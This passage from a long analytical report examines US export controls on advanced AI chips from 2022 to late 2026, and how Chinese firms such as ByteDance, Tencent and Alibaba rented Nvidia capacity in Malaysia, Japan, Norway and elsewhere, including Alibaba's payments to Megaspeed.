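The Bureau of Industry and Security's statement is good evidence that some Chinese companies bought chips through foreign subsidiaries, but it does not show the scale. The bureau named no company, chip model, quantity or country, and did not identify the reports it relied on. It also gave no dates, so some of the purchases may have come before the controls.

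The statement also mentioned both operating foreign data centers and "accessing" them, which could include renting computing power, so it can't be used to work out how many accelerators Chinese companies owned abroad.

The cloud companies' lists of regions do not provide the missing information because they leave out accelerators. ByteDance's later clusters in Malaysia and Norway do not provide it either, because other companies own the chips in them.

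License records would also miss these purchases, because a sale to a Singapore subsidiary needed no license under the 2022 rule. BIS had expected the rule to bring in about 1,700 more applications a year and received fewer. That count can't be used to estimate sales to subsidiaries abroad, since those sales required no application.

Until the 2023 rule, BIS also did not require American exporters to put the 3A090 or 4A090 classification on commercial invoices. A distributor in Singapore might have had to work out from the model name whether a server was controlled. BIS added the requirement partly to help foreign companies recognize controlled chips when they received them.

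### Chips already installed

The 2023 rule did not require Chinese companies to switch off or return chips they had bought lawfully. The headquarters test requires a license at the time of an export, reexport or transfer. An H100 that reached Alibaba's subsidiary in December 2022 and stayed in its rack did not trigger this requirement, so the subsidiary could keep using it and sell computing from it to customers in China.

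After November 17, 2023, Alibaba would have needed a license to send the chip from Singapore to its data center in Kuala Lumpur, because that would be a reexport to a company with a Chinese parent. It would also have needed a license to sell the chip to Tencent's subsidiary in Singapore, which would be a transfer within the country. A sale to a Singapore-owned company generally would not have needed one, as long as the chip was not going on to a Chinese buyer.

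The Bureau of Industry and Security said that a repair shop that takes equipment away becomes a new end user, because it uses the equipment for a different purpose, namely repair. The bureau rejected a commenter's argument that the end user stays the same because the shop will return the equipment. In the bureau's view, even a company that only stores the equipment is a new end user, but a technician who works on it at the owner's site is not, as long as the owner keeps possession and control.

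BIS did not discuss how this would affect a Chinese-owned data center in Singapore. By BIS's reasoning, a local repair shop would probably have needed a license to return an H100 to Alibaba's subsidiary, because the return would be another transfer to a company with a Chinese parent. The usual exceptions for repairs and replacement parts do not override controls of this type. Replacements for failed H100s would also have needed a license. A cluster bought during the gap could keep running, but its owner would have struggled to expand it or maintain its size.

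### Remote access stays open

When BIS wrote the headquarters test, it knew that Chinese companies could rent access to chips they could no longer buy. A commenter on the 2022 rule had warned that Chinese customers could run their computing work on machines in other countries, possibly including the United States, and had asked how the 2009 opinion fitted with the new controls. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do.

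BIS left the opinion in place and asked cloud providers whether they could identify customers developing large AI models and what rules might be needed, including a duty to verify customers' identities. Until BIS acted on the answers, a Chinese company that wanted H100s abroad could still rent them from an owner that passed the headquarters test.

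## Attempts to regulate remote access, 2024 to October 2026

In January 2024, BIS made its first proposal, a requirement that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. Several more attempts to regulate remote use followed at BIS and in Congress, but Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in Malaysia and Norway throughout the period.

### The customer-identification proposal of January 2024

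The proposal, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), grew out of worries about hacking and carried out two presidential orders. The first, from January 2021, concerned foreign hackers who rent American servers and quickly move to new ones after an attack. The second, from October 2023, extended this concern to AI models that could help with such attacks. Both orders rested partly on the president's emergency economic powers, so the proposal did not depend on whether computing counts as an export.

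American companies that rent out servers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses from which customers logged in. They would also have had to identify anyone who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it, and to report to the Commerce Department any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks.

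None of this would have stopped a Chinese company from renting. The department could have restricted or banned accounts only after an investigation found that a particular foreign customer had a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or that such activity was widespread among customers from a particular country.

The proposal also did not cover most of the data centers where Chinese companies were using chips abroad. It applied to American providers and to foreign companies reselling their services, but BIS excluded American providers' foreign subsidiaries. It would have placed no new duties on Alibaba's data centers in Singapore and Malaysia, on Aolani, which rents servers to ByteDance in Malaysia, or on the British neocloud Nscale. By contrast, a Singaporean company that resold an American provider's servers to ByteDance would have had to verify ByteDance's identity and report any training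 of a covered model.

When BIS first asked for comments in 2021, some commenters warned that skilled hackers would get around identity checks, and others warned that restrictions on accounts would drive foreign customers to non-American providers. When BIS published the full proposal, the i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that it gave no workable standard for deciding which AI training to report. The group also argued that the proposal did not account for how little some providers can find out about their customers.

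BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a later blog post by the identity-checking company VOVE ID, also describes the final rule as pending.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), the rule would have required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world or to transfer them within a country. Many sales would have been exempt.

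How easily a buyer could get chips depended largely on its country. Longterm Wiki's *Framework for AI Diffusion* describes three tiers of countries, based on trust and national security. The top tier included the United States and 18 close partners, such as Britain, Norway and Japan. China and the other arms-embargoed countries were in the bottom tier. Most of the world, including Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states, was in the middle tier.

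Outside the allied countries, companies without special authorization would have shared a cap of 50,000 GPUs per country, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. A government could have doubled its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, with about 36,000 B200s, would have used nearly three-quarters of the basic cap even if each B200 had counted as only one GPU.

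The special authorizations let data center operators that BIS had vetted in advance receive chips without a license for each shipment. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* notes that the rule split an existing program into Universal and National authorizations. A Universal authorization let a company from a top-tier country build in many places, while a National one covered a single country.

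Little would have changed for a data center owned by a Chinese company. Its suppliers had needed a license since the headquarters test took effect in November 2023, and BIS would still have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. BIS designed the new exceptions and authorizations for buyers that raised no security concerns.

The rule would have made more difference to companies that rented chips to Chinese customers. Aolani would have needed a license or an authorization for its B200s in Malaysia, which would have given BIS a chance to ask who was going to use them. The rule could do this without treating cloud computing as an export because it controlled the delivery of the machines. Nscale would probably have had an easier time, since it is British and its chips for ByteDance are in Norway. Britain and Norway were both in the top tier, for which the rule created a broad exception.

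BIS also put a new control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The control covered only the most advanced models whose developers kept the weights private, but it could apply to weights produced abroad with American technology. This mattered for rented computing because a Chinese customer could train a model on chips in Malaysia and take the model home without moving the chips.

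### Why the Diffusion Rule never applied

BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply, so they could study the rule and comment on it. On May 13, BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The rule had formally been in effect for four months, but companies had never had to comply with its main requirements.

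US allies were among the critics of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* reports. BIS said it would replace the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule was not formally repealed until November 2026.

### The May 2025 guidance on training models

On the same day, BIS published three guidance documents. One of them warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips. Another, a policy statement from BIS (2025), explained when existing law could require a license for training AI models on behalf of Chinese companies. It described three activities:

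- sending advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau;
- changing the use or user of chips that a provider already has, knowing that they will go toward such training;
- as an American person or company, providing support or services, knowing that they may assist such training.

These activities needed a license only if the company also knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. For example, the guidance did not require Nvidia to get a license to sell chips to Aolani even if Nvidia knew that ByteDance would use them to train an ordinary chatbot.

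Companies are not allowed to avoid "knowledge" by choosing not to look. The guidance could also contribute to a company's knowledge, according to Mondaq's *US export controls on AI diffusion officially paused*. A seller that had read BIS's warnings would find it harder to claim later that it suspected nothing.

The third document listed red flags, signs that should make a seller investigate before it ships. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion*, they covered chips routed through other countries, disguised end users and the misuse of data centers. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* says data centers were a worry partly because they could give countries of concern access to large numbers of chips for training. Most of the red flags would help a seller detect smuggling or a false buyer, but they were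 less useful with a customer like ByteDance, because Aolani already knew who it was and the chips were meant to stay in Malaysia.

The policy statement could matter more for chips already in Chinese-owned data centers than for new shipments, which needed a license anyway. For example, Alibaba's subsidiary might lawfully own H100s in Singapore, but an American engineer who knowingly helped it train a model there for military intelligence would have needed a license.

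BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models on behalf of Chinese companies if those models could support weapons or military intelligence, even if the foreign companies broke no rule. A listed neocloud could lose its supply of American chips. This threat was probably a stronger deterrent than the license requirement, because BIS would not have to prove what the neocloud had known.

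Even so, the guidance did not end large rentals, and ByteDance's plans with Aolani grew in early 2026.

### The ownership rule and its suspension

At the end of September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. BIS adds the stakes of different listed owners together (BIS, 2025).

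Suppose SenseTime and Sugon, which are both on the Entity List, held 30% and 20% of a data center company based in Malaysia. The company might pass the headquarters test because neither shareholder is its parent, but under the Affiliates Rule the two stakes would add up to 50%. It would then need a license for anything subject to US export controls, including ordinary servers.

The rule mattered much less for large Chinese companies that use foreign data centers but are not on the Entity List, such as ByteDance. It also did not cover renting as such, because selling computing time to a listed Chinese company would not make a Singapore-owned neocloud its affiliate.

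BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year on November 10, 2025. The suspension followed talks in South Korea between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, in which China agreed to suspend its new export restrictions on rare earths and magnets, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025).

A year later, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension by two months, to January 10, 2027. China did the same with its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities and said it was carrying out what the two sides had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

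### The Remote Access Security Act

In April 2025 Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the law to let BIS regulate remote access. *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a US-controlled item over a network from a different location. The definition covers only use that the Secretary of Commerce determines could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

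The bill would not ban any rentals by itself. BIS would first have to write a rule. It would have to inform two congressional committees but would not need their approval. In the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner gave the example of a Chinese company that wants to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data center. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could require a license for the rental.

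BIS could use the same power to control chips that a Chinese company already owned abroad, such as any H100s that Alibaba bought for Singapore before the headquarters test. It could require a license for engineers in Hangzhou to log in and use them. The other measures of these years gave BIS no comparable way to control ordinary commercial use of chips already in place.

The bill had strong support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists another 39 members as not voting. All 22 votes against came from Republicans, according to *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. Representative Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said in the debate that the House had passed the bill before.

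The Senate has been slower. Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a companion bill in December 2025, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*. Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed the House bill there in August 2026.

In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so a provider could choose not to report a Chinese customer it wanted to keep.

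The table compares the main measures as they stood in early November 2026, before the new remote access rule.

| Measure | Data center owned by a Chinese company | Non-Chinese owner renting to a Chinese customer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification proposal | No new duties in Asia or Europe | Duties only for US providers and their foreign resellers | No final rule found |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Chips still need a license, with presumption of denial | Chips need a license, exception or authorization; caps in many countries | Never enforced |
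| May 2025 guidance | Warns about US support and new uses of existing chips | License needed if the seller knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use | Issued |
| Affiliates Rule | Restricts companies at least half owned by listed ones | No effect on rental as such | Suspended |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS could require a license for remote use, even of chips already installed | BIS could require a license for the rental | Passed by the House only |

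### Why the gap stayed open

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act blamed the export control statute for the gap in controls on remote access. The statute authorizes BIS to regulate exports, reexports and transfers of items, and BIS had treated cloud computing as a service since 2009. Lawler told the House that existing controls on physical exports do not apply to remote access.

That is a good explanation for why BIS did not require a license each time a Chinese customer logged in, but it doesn't explain why BIS waited until November 2026 to control the chips that foreign data centers rented to Chinese customers. BIS had long been able to attach conditions to the export of a machine, and the Diffusion Rule would have required licenses for many of these chips. The November 2026 rule also controls the chips according to how a data center will use them (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues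 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS may have hoped that Congress would first give it clearer authority, which would have made a rule easier to defend in court. But it issued the rule under the existing statute, so it evidently did not think it needed a new law.

Industry opposition probably affected the customer-identification proposal more than the other measures. After the first round of comments, BIS left out foreign subsidiaries and decided not to require national identification numbers, as companies had wanted. The commenters' fear of losing customers was reasonable, since the proposal would have burdened American providers but not a Singaporean neocloud. But no direct evidence shows that their objections stopped the final rule, and those objections do not explain why the Remote Access Security Act stalled in the Senate after passing the House easily.

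The effect on allies was a more serious obstacle to the Diffusion Rule. BIS would have limited chips for all of Malaysia, including its banks and universities, to control what Aolani could rent to ByteDance. Governments that had done nothing wrong would have had to seek agreements with Washington to raise their quotas. The Trump administration was also moving toward larger chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which Amo criticized in the House debate. A narrower rule covering only data centers with large Chinese customers would have avoided much of the effect on allies, but the administration took 18 months to produce one.

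Trade talks with China may account for some of that delay. They clearly affected the Affiliates Rule, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes the latest suspension as part of the truce. In January 2026, the US government also began reviewing H200 exports to China case by case, which made it harder to argue that Chinese companies should not rent similar chips in Malaysia.

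However, there is no public evidence that the US promised China to leave remote access alone. The extended suspension of the Affiliates Rule took effect on November 9, 2026. Six days later, BIS (2026) announced its remote access rule. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. By then, at least, the White House was willing to restrict remote use while the truce continued.

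## Chinese companies rent Nvidia capacity abroad, 2024 to 2026

While BIS and Congress considered these measures, Chinese technology companies signed contracts to rent tens of thousands of Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Japan, Australia, Indonesia and northern Europe. Most public information about the deals comes from unnamed sources and the companies that own the chips, and the Chinese customers have said very little.

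### How the contracts work

In a large rental, the Chinese company usually starts by committing to pay for a block of capacity for several years, sometimes before the operator has bought the chips. The operator, which must not have a Chinese parent, uses the signed contract to borrow money, because lenders can see where the repayments will come from. It then buys the servers and installs them in its own building or a rented hall. The customer's engineers log in remotely and run their jobs from China or anywhere else.

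In July 2025, Datasection, a Japanese data center operator, agreed to buy 5,000 B200s for a site in Osaka for $272 million. A three-year customer contract worth $406 million supported the purchase, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news. After the price of the chips, the contract leaves $134 million for electricity, the building, staff, interest and any profit. If the customer gets all 5,000 chips around the clock, it pays a little over $3 per chip per hour.

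The chips will probably still work after three years, but faster ones will be on sale by then, so the operator may have to rent out the old ones for less. A lender therefore wants the first contract to cover most of the debt.

A contract like this lets a small company plan a very large cluster. Aolani had about $100 million of hardware when it planned to install $2.5 billion more for ByteDance. Tom's Hardware noted that it was unclear who was paying for the expansion. The $480 million loan that Aolani sought in November 2026 would cover less than a fifth of the $2.5 billion, so the rest would have to come from other sources, perhaps other lenders or advance payments by ByteDance.

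### Why the rentals were lawful

Before November 2026, these deals were generally lawful because the chips went to a permitted country, the buyer passed the headquarters test, and BIS treated remote computing as a service. But the operator had to be the real owner of the servers, and Aolani would have needed a license to hand its servers over to ByteDance.

The rentals were lawful both before and after the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, because companies never had to comply with the rule's chip controls. Some press accounts suggest that the rentals became safe only when the administration dropped the rule. TechSpot, for example, describes the rule as one that would have made leasing to Chinese customers a violation.

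In August 2026, BIS's enforcement staff were drawing up a list of countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The staff kept a separate list of countries with black markets that moved chips into China. Only the black-market trade was a crime. Chinese companies could even legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

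### ByteDance in Malaysia and northern Europe

ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani is the largest rental with a publicly known chip count. It involves 500 planned systems, each a rack of 72 B200s that Nvidia sells as a unit, for a total of 36,000 chips. Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, would supply the systems.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that ByteDance planned to use the cluster for AI research and development outside China and to meet growing demand from customers worldwide. Some of the chips would therefore run models for users outside China instead of training models for the Chinese market.

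It isn't clear how much of the cluster is running. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026) says the Journal described ByteDance in November 2026 as the main customer for Aolani's roughly $2.5 billion of hardware in Malaysia. That suggests much of the hardware had arrived, although Aolani was still trying to borrow money for chips at the time. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

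ByteDance rents 2,304 B200s in Norway from Nscale, according to *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026). Nscale also leases ByteDance capacity in Iceland, according to *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The Journal also reported that ByteDance accounts for nearly 70% of the business of DayOne, a data center developer with large sites in Malaysia. DayOne is mainly a landlord, so the figure is evidence about ByteDance's use of floor space and electricity, but it does not show who owns the chips there or whether they are accelerators.

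ByteDance also wanted to buy chips outright. According to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026), its Nvidia budget was roughly $12 billion for 2025, and it planned to raise this to about $14 billion for 2026 if Washington allowed sales of the relevant chips to China. The 2026 figure is more than five times the cost of the Aolani hardware. Renting abroad was one of ByteDance's several sources of chips, but it was the only lawful way for the company to use Blackwell chips on this scale.

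### Tencent in Japan, Australia and Indonesia

Datasection sold marketing services until 2024, when it moved into AI infrastructure. It owns the B200s in Osaka and rents out their computing power, according to Benzinga (2025). Soon after the Osaka deal, it signed a second three-year contract, worth $800 million, for a site in Sydney. The first 10,000 chips there, of the newer B300 model, were to cost $521 million.

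The two contracts total about $1.2 billion. According to a Financial Times passage that Wccftech reproduces, one large customer signed them for a significant portion of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips, and people familiar with the matter identified the customer as Tencent.

Datasection describes the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud companies. According to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*, almost all of Datasection's AI revenue comes through NauNau Japan, an intermediary in Tokyo, which accounted for 30.5 billion yen (about $200 million) in the year to March 2026. Datasection's accounts would therefore show this revenue as coming from another Japanese company.

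Barron's also named Tencent. Its source had learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, answered, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," when asked about Tencent, according to Asianet Newsable. Tencent is very probably the customer, but no public document confirms it, and the two news organizations that named it may have relied on overlapping sources.

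In May 2026 Datasection ordered another 5,080 B300s for Japan at a cost of $325 million, or about $64,000 per chip, compared with $52,000 for the first chips in Sydney. The two prices may not cover the same equipment.

Tencent also plans to rent about 6,000 GB300 chips from Nscale in Indonesia. Each GB300 module combines one ordinary processor with two B300 accelerators, so the deal could cover about 12,000 accelerators if the 6,000 figure refers to modules. The deal is part of roughly $3 billion in leases between Nscale and Chinese customers, a figure the Financial Times attributed to unnamed sources, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). The leases are at different stages, so some of the capacity may not exist yet.

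### Alibaba and the smaller AI companies

Less is public about what Alibaba rents. According to the Journal's November investigation, it was planning to use Nvidia servers at a BlackRock-backed site in Senawang, Malaysia. It also discussed a lease with Nscale but does not appear to have completed one. The Emirati company Damac has reportedly supplied it with Nvidia computing power, and Alibaba has paid Megaspeed, an operator that faces smuggling allegations.

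Alibaba's spending plans suggest that it rents far more than these reports show. Before the November 2026 rule, Tencent planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, and Alibaba planned to spend even more on Nvidia hardware overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report.

Smaller companies depend on foreign capacity too. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has warned that losing it could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a senior White House official accused it of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Renting the chips in Thailand was generally lawful at the time.

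In early November 2026, some Chinese companies tried to reserve more foreign capacity before Congress could pass the Remote Access Security Act. They feared that a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would help the bill pass. One large cloud company discussed reserving capacity internally, and smaller AI companies considered doing so in Southeast Asia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

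The table lists the deals for which a place and an owner are public. Several were still plans when the press reported them.

| Customer | Owner of the chips | Place | Chips | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | About $2.5 billion of hardware |
| ByteDance | Nscale | Norway | 2,304 B200s | Part of about $3 billion in leases |
| ByteDance | Nscale | Iceland | Not reported | Part of the same $3 billion |
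| Tencent, according to unnamed sources | Datasection | Osaka | 5,000 B200s | $406 million over three years |
| Tencent, according to unnamed sources | Datasection | Sydney | 10,000 B300s at first | $800 million over three years |
| Tencent | Nscale | Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300s | Part of the same $3 billion |

### Training Qwen and Doubao in Southeast Asia

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained their best-known models, Qwen and Doubao, partly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, they leased the computing from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia. Operators in Singapore said that demand from Chinese companies had grown since April 2025, when the US restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese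 market. The restriction left Chinese companies with fewer Nvidia chips available at home.

The newspaper's sources included people with direct knowledge of the deployments, people familiar with how the companies train their models, and a data center executive in Singapore. The executive called renting there "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the latest hardware legally.

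An operator knows who its customer is and how many chips the customer uses. It can probably also distinguish training, which keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, from answering users' requests, which varies over the day. But it would not normally know which model the chips are training. The newspaper would have needed a source closer to Alibaba or ByteDance to learn that, and some of its sources do seem to have been closer.

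The story's main weakness is that it says only that training took place "partly" abroad. TechSpot and Tom's Hardware do not give the number of chips or the share of training involved. The work abroad could have been the final training of a flagship model or only some of the work leading up to it. Neither account includes a response from Alibaba or ByteDance. Later reporting makes the story more believable, since ByteDance wanted the Aolani cluster partly for research and development, and Reuters described rented capacity abroad as a crucial workaround for Chinese companies training advanced models.

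### What stays in China

Chinese data rules limit what a company can do on rented chips abroad. It may have to do any training on Chinese users' data at home, even if it built the original model in Malaysia. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets companies send personal data abroad under certain conditions, although Tom's Hardware reports that private data cannot leave the country. Companies that want to send a lot of personal data must first pass a government security review. ByteDance would need to pass one before sending millions of users' conversations to Malaysia, and it could not count on approval.

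The rules matter less for the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Much of that text comes from public websites and books, which a company can copy to a foreign data center. The rules matter more for fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model to make it more useful, often using records of what users asked for and which answers they preferred.

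A model trained abroad is easy to bring back to China. One with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Chinese companies increasingly run their trained models on chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which TechSpot attributes to lower costs and less political risk. China has also banned foreign AI chips from data centers that receive state funding.

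DeepSeek did more of its training in China. According to the Financial Times' sources, it used a large stock of Nvidia chips that it had built up before the latest US bans. This stock is separate from the smuggled Blackwell chips that DeepSeek has also reportedly used. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou to help it prepare to train on Chinese chips.

Parekh reports from the Journal's investigation that Nvidia asked cloud operators outside China to keep Chinese customers below a share of their business that varied from 30% to 49%, and to push out Chinese managers and investors. ByteDance provided 73% of 2025 revenue at Nscale, an operator Nvidia had backed, well above any of those limits. Nvidia may have made the request later, or it may have measured the share by capacity instead of revenue.

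### How much computing is abroad

The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In October 2026, it estimated that Chinese AI companies got about 24% of their computing power from data centers abroad and another 22% from smuggled chips, according to *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*, an article on the South Korean news site iNews24 (Jeong [정], 2026).

The institute expected Chinese companies to have computing power equivalent to 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026, including the equivalent of 1 million abroad. The share abroad is 22%, slightly less than the 24% the institute gives elsewhere, perhaps because the figures refer to different dates.

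Before the November 2026 rule changed the outlook, the institute also projected that if existing trends continued, Chinese companies would have 8.8 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million abroad. Foreign data centers would have supplied more than 40% of that year's growth.

The known deals account for a small part of the first million. Those in the table add up to about 59,000 Blackwell chips, counting each GB300 as one. A B200 does 16-bit calculations about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so these chips equal roughly 135,000 H100s, or less than 14% of the institute's figure. Some of the chips are not running yet.

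Either most rentals have gone unreported or the institute's estimate is too high. The companies' budgets make the first explanation more likely. At the price of the Aolani hardware, the $4.2 billion that Tencent planned to spend on Nvidia in 2027 would pay for about 60,000 B200s, as many chips as in all the known deals combined. Part of that money may have been for chips that Tencent hoped to buy in China, but Alibaba planned to spend more abroad than Tencent did, and hardly any of its rentals are public.

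Trade figures give a rough upper limit on the number of chips Chinese customers could rent in part of Southeast Asia. According to Parekh, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council put 2026 imports of AI chips into Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at about $80 billion. At Aolani's price, that would buy about 1.15 million B200s, equivalent to 2.6 million H100s. The three countries therefore imported enough chips to supply the institute's figure of one million. But Chinese customers must rent well below the total, because American cloud companies also build there and smugglers have moved some chips on to China.

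Nvidia reported $12.4 billion of revenue from China in the six months through July 2026, about 7% of its total. Culper Research, an investment firm that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, estimated that Chinese demand accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the company's previous fiscal year. The two figures cover different periods, but they differ mainly because Culper also counted customers outside China. A sale to Aolani for ByteDance's use could count as Chinese demand by that method, even if Nvidia records it as a sale to Malaysia. Culper's financial interest gives it a reason to choose a high number. Its estimate also does not separate rented chips from smuggled ones.

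Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. They compared the number of chips leaving factories with the number in known data centers outside China and found many missing. They also used trade statistics. When a server made in Taiwan travels to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, but China records an import of Taiwanese origin. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. Some of those servers contain only ordinary processors, which are legal to sell, but the ones arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests they are AI servers.

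This method finds only chips that physically entered China, not those in Malaysia that Chinese customers use remotely. The 1.5 gigawatts should therefore be compared with the institute's 22% for smuggled chips, not its 24% for computing abroad.

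## Alibaba's payments to Megaspeed and the US blacklisting of Apex

Alibaba's largest known rental deals abroad are with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia servers and rented out their computing power in Southeast Asia. US investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, along with Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Alibaba subsidiary that had paid Megaspeed. Both companies' owners deny wrongdoing, and the press had reported no criminal charges against Megaspeed when BIS listed it. The public evidence is mostly corporate filings and internal records that journalists obtained, and it covers the money in much more detail than where the chips went.

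### The first agreement and the first shipments

Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its parent is now Swiftdata, another Singapore company. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed many of its server orders.

Apex is newer, with corporate records dating it to July 2023, and its registered address is a Singapore building that Alibaba leases with its shopping subsidiary Lazada, according to Cheong and Liang (2026) in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. Liang (2026) reports in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* that Apex belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company ultimately owned by Alibaba Group. Because Alibaba is run from China, Apex fails the headquarters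 test even though it is registered in Singapore and its holding company is in the Cayman Islands.

In January 2024, two months after the test took effect, Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed. Bloomberg found the agreement in Singapore corporate records, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement let Megaspeed rent AI computing power to Alibaba.

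The same records show that Apex paid Megaspeed up to about $474 million in advance on June 18, 2024, and that Megaspeed offered shares in Speedmatrix as collateral. In an agreement dated the same day, Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex, which could claim them if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. Cheong and Liang found that this pledge was still active on November 11, 2026.

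The person close to Alibaba described the payment as a deposit, which is common in such rentals. The timing fits, since Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia chips began within a week of the payment, according to customs records cited by Bloomberg. Apex's money therefore probably helped pay for the first shipments, though customs records do not show who financed them.

Apex was a customer, but it also acted like a lender by supplying cash and taking collateral. Aolani, by comparison, sought a bank loan for the chips that ByteDance would use.

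However, Apex might have struggled to use the collateral. Because Apex had a Chinese parent, it would have needed a US license to take over any advanced chips if Speedmatrix had defaulted. If Apex had taken the shares instead, Speedmatrix would also have had a Chinese parent and failed the headquarters test for new purchases. The simplest remedy would have been to have the servers sold to a buyer without a Chinese parent.

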